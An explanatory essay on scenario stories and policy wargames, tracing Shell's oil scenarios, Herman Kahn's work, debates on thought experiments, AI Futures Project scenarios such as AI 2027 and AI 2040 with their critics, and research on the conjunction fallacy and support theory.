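# Scenario Stories and Wargames as Persuasion and as Evidence for Policy

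## What are scenario stories and policy wargames?

Scenario stories and policy wargames are two ways to present a possible future to people who must make decisions about it. A scenario story describes future events in order, often with dates. In a policy wargame, people play the roles of governments, companies or armies, make decisions, and then deal with the results. Armed forces, oil companies and public agencies have used such methods for decades, and some artificial intelligence researchers have adopted them more recently.

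One of the best-known scenario stories comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where the economist Pierre Wack headed a planning group in the 1970s. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that the group presented the story to Shell's top managers in September 1972. In rough outline, it begins in 1975, when the Teheran agreement, which fixes what the exporting governments take on each barrel of oil, comes up for renegotiation. Most exporting countries are nearing the technical limit of what they can pump, and the others could pump more but have no good use for the extra money. By the end of the year the exporters have raised their prices substantially, and the importing countries, short of energy and facing larger bills, suffer an economic shock.

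The same claim can be made as an argument. Demand for imported oil is growing faster than before, and soon there will be no spare capacity. No exporting country has both large reserves and an economy that could absorb the income from pumping them. Saudi Arabia, which would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, is better off leaving oil in the ground than selling it and holding money that loses value to inflation. The exporters therefore have reason to limit production, and the price will rise sharply.

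Someone who rejects the argument can say which premise is false. In the story, a reader has to infer the same premises from the events. The story also adds details that the argument does not need, such as the year of the price shock. The shock came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in the story, after Arab producers had imposed an embargo. That mistake counts against the story as a forecast but barely weakens the argument.

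### Scenarios, forecasts and fiction

Futurists have never agreed on what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reported that scholars in the field openly admit their confusion about the word. Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who brought it into planning, meant a hypothetical chain of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. His account, from a 1967 book with Anthony Wiener, is online as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. Others apply the word to any picture of an alternative future, with or without events leading up to it. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) lists this broader use among the common confusions in the literature and gives a narrower sense limited to stories. The narrower sense works best for weighing warnings, so a scenario here is a sequence of future events described as possible but not necessarily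 likely.

In a scenario forecast, writers try to describe what they think will happen, and anyone can later check how accurate they were. Speculative fiction also describes imagined futures, but novelists choose events for their interest or meaning and don't have to say whether they will happen.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote AI 2027, a story that gives dates for events in the near future of AI. In an interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he said that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would actually happen. He called most fiction dangerous to learn from for that reason. The two kinds of story differ in how the author chooses events, though the prose may look the same. The writer Scott Alexander reworked AI 2027 several times to make it more engaging, but Kokotajlo said the events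 remained the team's best guess.

Readers cannot see an author's purpose, though, and an author can sincerely predict something and also want to alarm people about it. Dates help because outsiders can check them. Kokotajlo also recalled a workshop at AI Impacts, a small forecasting group, where all the participants had to write down how they expected the future to go. Some wrote timelines that started from the present, but many others invented a character and described a day in that person's life.

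### Tabletop exercises and wargames

A story's author decides everything in it. In an exercise, other people also have a say, and tabletop exercises and wargames differ in how much say those people have.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants respond to a scripted crisis, usually within a few hours. CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill* describes the seven types of exercise that American emergency planners use, each based on either discussion or operations. Tabletops are discussion-based. The most elaborate operations-based type is the full-scale exercise, which requires a large site, props and people to watch over safety, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from FEMA, the US federal emergency agency.

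In a wargame, the players' decisions affect the sequence of events and are affected by it, and no actual forces take part, according to a standard 1990 definition by Peter Perla that the Naval Postgraduate School quotes. NATO's wargaming handbook names three elements: players who decide, friction from the mechanics of the game, and feedback to the players on the results of their decisions. A set of rules, a computer model or a human umpire must determine those results, a step wargamers call adjudication. The US Army War College's *Wargame Handbook* (2015) notes that a game often cannot go on until players make decisions nobody had anticipated. A finished story cannot change in response to such decisions. A tabletop exercise becomes a wargame if its organisers rewrite the script in response to what participants do.

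### Possible, plausible, probable, or worth preparing for

The author of a scenario may have any of four claims in mind, and each needs different support.

The weakest claim is that an outcome is possible. One coherent path is enough to establish this, and to refute it a critic has to find a step that cannot occur. Showing that an outcome is plausible takes more. For Kahn, the story must start from a reasonable picture of the present, and the people in it must behave as analysts and policymakers expect such people to behave. Kahn valued plausibility but warned planners not to consider only plausible scenarios, because many sequences of events in history would have seemed implausible beforehand.

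Calling an outcome probable means comparing it with everything that might happen instead. A single story, however well made, doesn't include that comparison. Its author has to base the comparison on something outside the story, such as past frequencies, a trend, or a considered numerical estimate.

The fourth claim is that an outcome deserves preparation whatever its probability. Kahn defended his scenarios of war partly by arguing that planners have a responsibility to consider the many ways things can go wrong. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since nobody can prepare for every imaginable disaster. It usually means that a small probability is enough. If a precaution costs $1 and would avert a loss of $100, it pays for itself on average once the chance of the loss exceeds 1 per cent. An author who makes this claim should roughly estimate the cost of the precaution and the harm it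 would avert, and give a reason to think the probability is not far below the level that would justify the precaution.

Many disputes about scenarios arise because author and reader have different claims in mind. The first of the five scenarios for 2040 in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Exploring futures of fundamental rights in the European Union* describes climate disasters, economic collapse and wars over resources converging between 2030 and 2032. The EU's cooperative response succeeds so well that other countries change how they resolve conflicts, ecosystems gain legal personhood, and war becomes unthinkable. The agency presents this scenario as plausible and wants officials to test their policies against it and the other four, so a reader who objects that it will not happen is disputing a claim the agency does not make. A better objection would be that economic collapse and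 resource wars might not lead states to cooperate more. Kokotajlo met the same misunderstanding with a forecast. He told jasmi.news that some people had taken AI 2027 as a statement of what will happen, when he meant it as a best guess among many branches and thought the chance of that exact story extremely small.

The usual words for these claims do little to distinguish them. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed 264 people diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK, along with a current figure for each. They asked one group for "probable" high and low future values, another for "plausible" ones and a third for "surprising" ones. The "surprising" group gave wider ranges on both topics. The "plausible" and "probable" groups showed no significant difference for COVID-19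 deaths and differed only slightly for house prices. Scenario planners favour the word "plausible" because they expect it to make people think beyond what is probable, but it had little effect in this experiment. The participants worked alone online for about 20 minutes and produced numbers instead of reading stories, so the result is only indirect evidence about readers. Even so, some readers will probably take "plausible" to mean "fairly likely" when an author means "conceivable".

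Planners disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, set out both sides. Opponents, who mostly follow the practice at Shell, say that a number makes a plausible story look like a prediction, that the least likely scenario may be the most threatening, and that teams can agree on which stories are plausible but rarely on how likely they are. They advise managers to consider all the scenarios in a set equally likely, which is itself a judgement about probability and an odd one to make without evidence.

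Millett replies that managers typically do not treat scenarios equally anyway. They favour the ones they find attractive, and asking them for probabilities makes them state their assumptions and consider likely futures they would rather dismiss. At the Battelle research institute, he worked with software in which experts assigned starting probabilities to the possible outcomes of up to 24 factors, then judged how each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others. The program adjusted the probabilities and sorted the resulting scenarios by how often they occurred. Millett argues from his experience of more than 100 projects but does not compare decisions made with and without probabilities. He concludes only that probabilities suit organisations that have the time for them and are comfortable with them.

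### Kahn, RAND and the Prussian game

Kahn began writing scenarios in the 1950s at RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force. Written like film synopses, they traced alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to Millett, they convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some desirable and some not. No two nuclear powers had ever fought such a war, so Kahn proposed scenarios as artificial case histories to make up for the lack of real ones. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, he went beyond the fighting in *On Thermonuclear War*, estimating casualties and describing how survivors would live and rebuild. His detractors considered him a cynical cold warrior.

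Kahn responded to the criticism that scenarios may be so unrealistic that they mislead. He argued that a scenario is not a tool for prediction, and that critics should attack particular scenarios rather than the method. This defense is reasonable but limited. If scenarios make no predictions, events cannot prove them wrong, so readers have no track record to help them judge a given scenario.

Wargaming is the older of the two practices. In the early nineteenth century, Prussian officers fought imaginary battles on maps, and an umpire decided the results of their moves. German officers still invoke this tradition. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's Chief of Defence, writes in the Bundeswehr's wargaming handbook that the federal government's coronavirus crisis team, which he led, used the "Prussian wargame method" to think through the next wave of infections. At RAND in the 1950s, analysts extended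 gaming from battles to political crises, with players acting as governments. Stories and games have remained closely linked since then. Kokotajlo's team, for example, paused at the strangest points of AI 2027 to run wargames and took ideas from them.

### Why Shell wrote several futures

Shell turned to scenarios because its planners had lost faith in forecasts. In 1965 the company had introduced a system for planning six years ahead, which in effect assumed that current trends would continue. Studies with longer horizons then suggested that the oil market would change from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. Wack, who then worked for Shell's French company, knew Kahn's scenarios and tried the technique on France. He combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open its oil market, to get four futures. These gave managers little help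 because they only quantified uncertainties that were already obvious.

Wack argued that forecasts are often right while conditions stay much the same, so managers come to rely on them, but that they fail at turning points, when a whole strategy may depend on them. He doubted that better technique would fix this, and wanted planners to separate what was already settled from what was still open. In his example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, one can say with confidence that high water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. Comparing several possible futures makes it easier to separate the two. Whatever appears in all of them may already be settled, and where they differ, the company needs a strategy that can cope with more than one result.

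The 1972 set also had a persuasive purpose. It contained six scenarios in two families. The A family, from which the story of 1975 comes, began with a disruption of supply and followed three responses: one led by private enterprise, one led by governments, and none at all. The B family started from the assumption most Shell managers held, that enough oil would somehow be available, and spelled out what would have to be true for them to be right. One version required about ten years of low economic growth. Another, which the planners named "three miracles", required all of the following:

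- Exploration had to succeed in every oil province at once, although Shell's own specialists gave each province only a 30 per cent chance.
- The exporting countries had to run down their reserves to suit their customers.
- No war, accident or surge in demand could occur, because the system would have no capacity to spare.

Wack wanted managers to read this and give up the assumption. He regarded the A family as the most likely outcome, and in 1973 his group dropped the B family and treated the disruption as certain, with only its timing and size unknown. Wack had a favourite future and used the others to argue against the forecast his managers already believed, though a reader who sees several futures side by side may suppose that the author has no favourite.

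Shell's 1973 set included two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. The planners did not believe in either, but used them to measure regret, which is the difference between the result of the action taken and the best result possible in the future that occurred. Here, regret was what Shell would lose by preparing for a shock that came late.

Shell (2013), in a book for the fortieth anniversary of its scenarios, states that its decision-makers were mentally prepared for the crisis because they had imagined it. Wack reported that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios. His figure deserves more weight than the anniversary account because he reported limited uptake despite having every reason to make the method look good. He credited the 1973 scenarios with more success, but the embargo followed within months,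 and he acknowledged that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts.

Wack later thought that six scenarios had been far too many. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), an account of his methods, gives his ideal as three, one of them a surprise-free future that managers will recognise as their own. The others should differ from it in kind, because when futures vary along a single scale, such as high, medium and low growth, readers are tempted to take the middle one as the forecast. Kokotajlo accepts that readers are even more tempted to treat a single published story as a forecast. He proposes that many authors write alternatives, so that readers see a tree of futures. AI 2027 has two endings, and a contest for further scenarios drew about 15 entries, most of which he thought poor.

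## What can a story show that an argument leaves out?

A writer who turns an argument into a dated story has to decide things the argument leaves open, such as who acts first and what they know at the time. A claim such as "regulation will keep pace" has to become a law that a particular legislature passes by a particular date. Defenders of scenario writing think the writer learns from these decisions. The work can show that an outcome is possible, and it can also expose contradictions. If two assumptions cannot both hold in the same year, the writer will probably notice on reaching that year. Writers may also find steps that nobody had considered.

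Kokotajlo gave jasmi.news several examples of such discoveries. In 2021 he wrote a scenario that ran year by year to 2026. Because it had everyone talking to chatbots, he had to work out what the chatbots would say when asked about their feelings and opinions. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers, and that users would then demand more personality. In an unpublished scenario, he noticed that when one AI company pulls ahead, the companies behind it gain a reason to call for safety rules. During a wargame for AI 2027, players proposed using advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, which would let two governments check whether each other's leaders were keeping to a treaty. In the game, a president also used the detectors to test officials' loyalty, which set off a coup and a countercoup.

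Finding these ideas while writing or playing did not make them more likely to be true. Nobody has built such a lie detector, for instance. The idea about lagging companies is easier to assess because it can be stated without the story and compared with how lagging firms have behaved in other industries. So it is unclear whether a story can support a conclusion or only help people find arguments that do. Philosophers of science have had much the same dispute about thought experiments.

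### Are thought experiments arguments in disguise?

Galileo's falling stones are the standard example. Aristotle's followers held that heavier bodies fall faster. On that view, if someone ties a light stone to a heavy one and drops the pair, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. Galileo concluded from this contradiction that bodies of different weights fall at the same speed, and he seems to have learned this without dropping anything.

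John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that a thought experiment like this is just a picturesque argument. In *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?* (1996), he maintained that one can rewrite any thought experiment as an argument from stated or unstated assumptions, and that it justifies its conclusion only as far as that argument does. On this view, the stones and the string add nothing to the justification. Norton later pointed to pairs of thought experiments that reach opposite conclusions. Both may be vivid, so choosing between them requires finding the faulty premise.

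Tamar Gendler answered him in *Galileo and the Indispensability of Scientific Thought Experiment* (1998). A stubborn Aristotelian can escape the contradiction, for example by saying that the pair's speed depends on whether the tied stones count as one body or two. The premises alone don't rule this out, but anyone who pictures the stones can see that it is absurd. For Gendler, imagining the case gives people a reason, missing from the written argument, to reject the escape. In a later paper she asked readers whether four elephants would fit in their neighbour's living room. People answer by picturing the room, and may reach a true belief without deducing it from anything they could state.

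Nancy Nersessian proposed an explanation for this in *In the Theoretician's Laboratory* (1992). A person following a thought experiment builds a mental model of the situation and changes it step by step, drawing on knowledge of how things behave that they may never have put into words. They can write down the argument afterwards, but they needed the model to reach it. Norton can reply that this unspoken knowledge is just another premise and someone should state it.

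Norton's view implies that readers of a scenario should extract its argument, ignore any dates and characters it doesn't need, and believe the conclusion only as far as the premises support it. If one story about AI ends in disaster and another in prosperity, readers learn little until they find the premise on which the two differ. Kokotajlo similarly recommends that two people who have each written a dated scenario look for the point where their futures diverge and argue about that.

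Gendler and Nersessian would expect readers who kept only the argument to lose something. In a story, two hostile governments might open their data centres to each other's inspectors within three years. A diplomat reading it may feel sure that this is too fast well before she can say which premise is wrong. Her doubt is evidence because she has watched governments negotiate.

That defence depends on people having relevant experience. People have handled stones all their lives, and officials know how ministries behave, but nobody has dealt with a machine that outperforms the best humans at everything. A reader's sense of what such a machine would do next may come mostly from films. Norton's demand for explicit premises therefore seems right for the steps in a scenario that involve such a machine, but an expert's unexplained doubt deserves some weight where the scenario deals with familiar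 institutions.

### How scenario scrutiny tests a policy

The AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo heads, wants people to use stories to find faults in their own policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to describe a plausible future in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If some actor has not, the writer should explain why.

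The post criticises the policy of beating China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can, like people, do a wide range of tasks. The post quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. The country might hack Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, license the technology to China, or simply enjoy the economic growth. People who call for winning the race rarely say which of these they want. Retraining programmes may have suited earlier waves of automation, but a writer whose story follows displaced office workers into new jobs has to ask how soon AI will do those jobs too.

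The group finds that legal liability works badly in the world of AI 2027. There, the leading American company is speeding up its own research with an AI system it may not be able to trust, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A strict liability law might have stopped some risky products earlier, but it does little to change the company's choice at that moment. The group accepts that liability could still be useful as part of a larger package, or for someone who thinks malicious use is the main danger.

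The most convincing example comes from the group's own work. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. When they wrote this down, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, then changed their policy priorities to match. Someone could have found the gap by argument alone, since it takes only two premises to state, but writing the events in order made it hard to overlook.

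A proposal that passes the test may still be bad. The group compares it to a building firm's bid, where blueprints and cost estimates do not earn the firm the contract but do help the client to reject unrealistic plans. It also admits that the method has costs:

- A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles.
- It follows one path, so readers cannot tell which steps the authors are confident about or which ones matter to the conclusion.
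- Writers can become more confident while remaining confused about parts they skipped over, and can overrate a future because they have described it in detail.

For the last reason especially, the group wants policies that would also work in other plausible futures.

Scenario planners, like those at Shell, start from several futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six uncertainties into five futures and deliberately leaves out any intervention by the UK government. Officials can then try a policy in each one. The AI Futures Project writes the policy into the story from the start, which lets it follow the consequences in more detail. But the same people then choose both the policy and the world it has to work in, and they may make that world too favorable to the policy.

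### What critics found in AI 2040

AI Futures Project published a full-length example, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. The deal delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Under this "Plan A", AI research becomes public and inspectors monitor the data centres where it takes place. The group recommends that governments adopt the plan but does not predict that they will. It does present the plan's later effects as predictions.

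In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson describes a serious difficulty he found by following the plan forward in time. While the deal holds, countries pause software progress but keep building data centres. By his reading, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. As he understands the group's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore run about 25 times faster than it would have without the deal, and by 2040 about 600 times faster, so that a process that would have taken a year might take a day.

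Kokotajlo gave a lower estimate in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a legal and policy site, guessing that ten times the computing power would make progress about three times faster. At that rate, progress would be about nine times faster in 2033 and about 80 times faster in 2040, which would still make a breakdown much more dangerous.

The plan's remedy is to put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could easily destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. Davidson doubts that a government would go through with it. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents attacks. Here, it would discourage the wronged country from enforcing the deal, because it would lose its own data centres in return. To stop a quick recovery, both countries would also have to lose their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the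 economy.

Davidson had raised the problem in comments on a draft, and he remains sympathetic to the plan. He leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software advance slowly. His criticism is an argument that readers can follow without the story, but he needed the story's dates and quantities to make the calculation. A general call for a treaty to slow AI down would not have supplied them.

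After publication, Kokotajlo told Lawfare about another weakness: almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious American regulation might be easier to achieve first and would make the deal more likely. He called this the main criticism that had persuaded him. The team had not put the steps in that order despite a year of detailed work, so writing a scenario can also entrench a mistaken sequence in its writers' minds.

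Other critics object to the test itself. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog wrote that it is no use asking what serves a country's interests when leaders act from ego or whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. The team replied that the question is only a sanity check, and that a plan may rely on a president acting against his incentives if the writers give a reason to expect it. Another reader complained that scenario writers assume, without saying so, who has the authority to order a pause and who will obey without enforcement. This is a good objection, but writers can meet it by naming the person or body that gives each order and saying what happens if others refuse.

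Friedman raises a harder objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a stress test cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. He reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that their own analysis put the chance of the agreement collapsing or being badly weakened within ten years at about 48 per cent. He also sees a bargaining problem, because China would want access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make.

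Part of Friedman's objection has a fair answer. Anyone who recommends a policy has to imagine its adoption in order to say what it would do, and a low chance of adoption does not show that the policy would fail. A critic also can't dismiss a scenario just because it contains something unlikely. As the blogger Zvi points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely. Friedman's objection is strongest against the assumption that governments would keep choosing the deal after they signed it, through changes of leadership and shifts in power. This is a critical assumption, meaning that the conclusion no longer follows without it, and it falls in the part of the story offered as prediction.

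The policy researcher Séb Krier thought that Plan A was so detailed that it left too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects that criticism. In *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors replies to another critic by describing a fairly loose structure, in which governments accept research transparency and destructible data centres but otherwise handle problems case by case. When a story is detailed, readers can easily assume that its authors want equally detailed rules.

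### How much should a coherent story change a reader's mind?

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why a failed attempt to write a scenario can be more informative than a successful one.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain treaty could hold for a decade. Capable authors then try to write a coherent story in which it does. They have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if the treaty could hold, and a 60 per cent chance if it could not. The second figure is that high because good writers can tell coherent stories about many things that could not happen.

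The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a successful story it is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. The reader started with odds of 1 to 9, so the new odds are 1.5 to 9, which is a probability of about 14 per cent. For a failure the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25, and the probability falls to about 3 per cent.

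| Result of the attempt | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors write a coherent story | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 14% |
| Authors try and fail | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | about 3% |

Writing a plausible scenario multiplies the odds by one and a half, while failing to write one divides them by four. This fits the AI Futures Project's advice to treat a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement and the inability to write one as a serious warning.

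How much an attempt to write a coherent story should change a reader's mind depends on how strictly people judge coherence. If writers could produce an acceptable story 85 per cent of the time even when the claim was false, success would raise the reader's probability for the claim only from 10 to about 10.5 per cent, and failure would lower it to about 7 per cent. A demanding outside reviewer therefore makes both success and failure more informative.

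Failure to write a story also counts as evidence only if the writers were capable and really tried. A hostile critic, for example, may give up early. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he especially wanted optimists to write out in detail how AI would go well, including who would control it and how they would make it safe. He thought many people at AI companies were too busy to write scenarios, so the shortage of detailed optimistic stories is weak evidence that no one could write one.

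Readers rarely see the stories that fail, because authors tend to abandon them and publish ones that work. The AI Futures Project suggests that people seldom test their own proposals with stories because they might find uncomfortable problems. Testing a rival's proposal takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. Authors could publish the drafts that failed and say where they failed, as the group did when it described the missing verification technology.

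### Does working through scenarios improve judgement?

The examples so far come mostly from people who like the method. Experiments provide some independent evidence, but they tested scenario planning rather than scenario scrutiny.

In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. A person may accept a plan with an 80 per cent chance of success but reject one with a 20 per cent chance of failure. They gave management students a strategic decision to work on and compared scenario planning with more conventional planning tools. They reported that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved the quality of decisions. A classroom exercise has no real outcome, so "quality" here cannot mean that the decisions turned out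 well.

For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues ran field experiments in which experts judged long-term investments in transport infrastructure before and after working with scenarios. Experts tended to favour an investment more after working with a scenario in which it would be useful, and less after one in which it would not. Those who had considered several scenarios also moved towards more flexible investments, which could serve more than one future.

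Flexibility is a sensible response to uncertainty, though it usually means giving something up. The other finding is less reassuring, because experts who see only one scenario may favour whatever would do well in it, even if that scenario is unlikely. The experiments also could not show that the revised judgements were more accurate, because the results of the investments would not be known for many years.

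In both experiments, participants worked through scenarios as part of a decision, which is closer to what planners do than to reading AI 2027 on a website. Researchers could test scenario scrutiny directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give two groups the same policy proposal, asking one to write out its adoption year by year and the other to list arguments for and against it. Independent experts would then count the genuine flaws each group found.

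## Why do detailed stories seem more likely than they are?

The AI Futures Project warns that writers can overestimate how likely a future is because they have described it in detail. Readers can make the same mistake, because the details that make a story convincing also make it less likely to come true exactly as written.

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. This theorem is called the conjunction rule, written P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and it holds because A happens whenever A and B both happen. Each event a writer adds to a story therefore lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged.

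Small reductions in probability soon combine into a large one. In the invented story below, a drought in one country brings down the government of another. Each step has a probability of 0.8 if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability that everything up to this point happens |
|---|---|
| A drought ruins the harvest in a large grain-exporting country | 0.80 |
| Its government bans grain exports | 0.64 |
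| Other exporters do the same | 0.51 |
| The world price of grain doubles | 0.41 |
| Riots break out in a poor importing country | 0.33 |
| That country's government falls | 0.26 |

A reader who checks each step separately will find it likely, but the whole story has only about a one in four chance of coming true. Even if each step had a probability of 0.9, that chance would be only about one in two.

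### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983.

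The invasion and suspension together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, but the forecasters' estimates were higher for the two together. In their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman reported average estimates (geometric means) of 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The gap was proportionally smaller among 245 Canadian students, who gave a 2.2 per cent chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1 per cent chance to an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California.

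Each person in these studies saw only one version of the question, so no individual broke the rule. In other experiments people saw both statements and still broke it. In October 1980, a few months after Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people in Oregon ranked possible results for him if he reached the 1981 final. Seventy-two per cent ranked losing the first set but winning the match as more likely than losing the first set.

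Tversky and Kahneman checked whether the original participants might have taken "lose the first set" to mean "lose the first set and the match". They showed 56 other people possible sequences of sets and asked which ones fitted each statement. Nearly all of them said that "lose the first set" fitted a match in which Borg lost the first set but went on to win.

The psychologists argue that people asked for a probability often judge something easier instead. They may judge how well an event fits what they know of a person or situation, and winning fitted what they knew of Borg. They may also judge how strongly a cause would lead to an effect. An invasion of Poland would give the superpowers an obvious reason to break off relations, so the two events together can seem likely even if the invasion itself is unlikely.

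An experiment about a health survey supports the idea that a detail makes a story seem more likely when it helps to explain the event. Asked about a randomly chosen man, 58 per cent of the students thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers made the man over 55 a second, unrelated person, the proportion fell to 29 per cent. The added detail was just as probable as before but no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

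A stated motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation. Some judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee, and others judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. On average, students ranked the version with the motive higher. Tversky and Kahneman found this effect when the motive was plausible but not one that people would have thought of immediately. Scenario writers routinely supply such motives because readers want to know why a government or company acts as it does.

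A more specific forecast can be more useful even though it is less likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a forecast of 6 to 9 per cent inflation, which may be more useful than one of 3 to 12 per cent. They thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

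### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Imagining an event may make people think it more likely, even without any argument or evidence. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

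In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. Imagining a good season had no such effect on predictions of the team's win-loss record.

In both experiments, some students also had to explain the event they imagined, but their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. Carroll concluded that people judge an event as more likely when they can picture it easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The heart-attack experiment suggests that causal connections matter too. A scenario usually gives people both an explanation and something to picture.

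In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported similar effects for events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

Imagining an outcome doesn't always make people less accurate. Carter won, so the students who imagined his victory ended up closer to the result. But they were only following the researcher's instructions, which were as arbitrary as the instruction to imagine Ford winning. Someone who reads a single scenario is in much the same position, because its author has chosen which future to picture. Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, may strengthen the effect, but a brief instruction was enough to produce it in these students.

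### Why listing more routes raises the total

The conjunction rule concerns a single path, such as the one from a drought to the fall of a government. People also misjudge how likely an outcome is when someone lists several ways it could come about. To explain this, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

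"Death in an accident" covers exactly the same deaths as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident". People generally give the second description a higher probability, because it reminds them of cases they might not have considered. The theory represents this with a simple formula:

judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here H is the outcome in question, A is the alternative, and s is support, the strength of the evidence a person can call to mind for each.

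Suppose a reader's support for "the government falls" is 2 and for "the government survives" is 3. She will judge the chance of a fall to be 2/5, or 40 per cent. Someone then asks her how likely the government is to fall because of food riots, a military coup, a lost vote in parliament or any other cause. The outcome is the same, but the list may raise its support to 4, which would raise her estimate to 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Listing ways the government could survive would lower the estimate.

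This makes it harder to correct the influence of one story by publishing several. Kokotajlo wants many authors to write alternatives to AI 2027. If most of these alternatives describe different routes to disaster, the longer list alone may make readers more worried. A set of scenarios can therefore mislead readers about the probability of disaster even when they know that each story is unlikely.

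Support theory also predicts that when people judge only an event and its opposite, the two probabilities will add up to 100 per cent. When people divide the possibilities into three or more, their estimates will tend to add up to more than that. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues noted earlier evidence that the probabilities of an event and its opposite can add up to less than 100 per cent, and their own experiments found totals both above and below it. The basic effect of listing more routes may be common, but it does not always occur.

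### What scenarios did to Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for scoring the predictions of political experts, tested scenario consultants' claim that imagining a wider range of futures makes people less overconfident. He asked experts to imagine various ways Canada might break up, and ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006).

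Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to roughly 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent on average. They also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, which made them less accurate.

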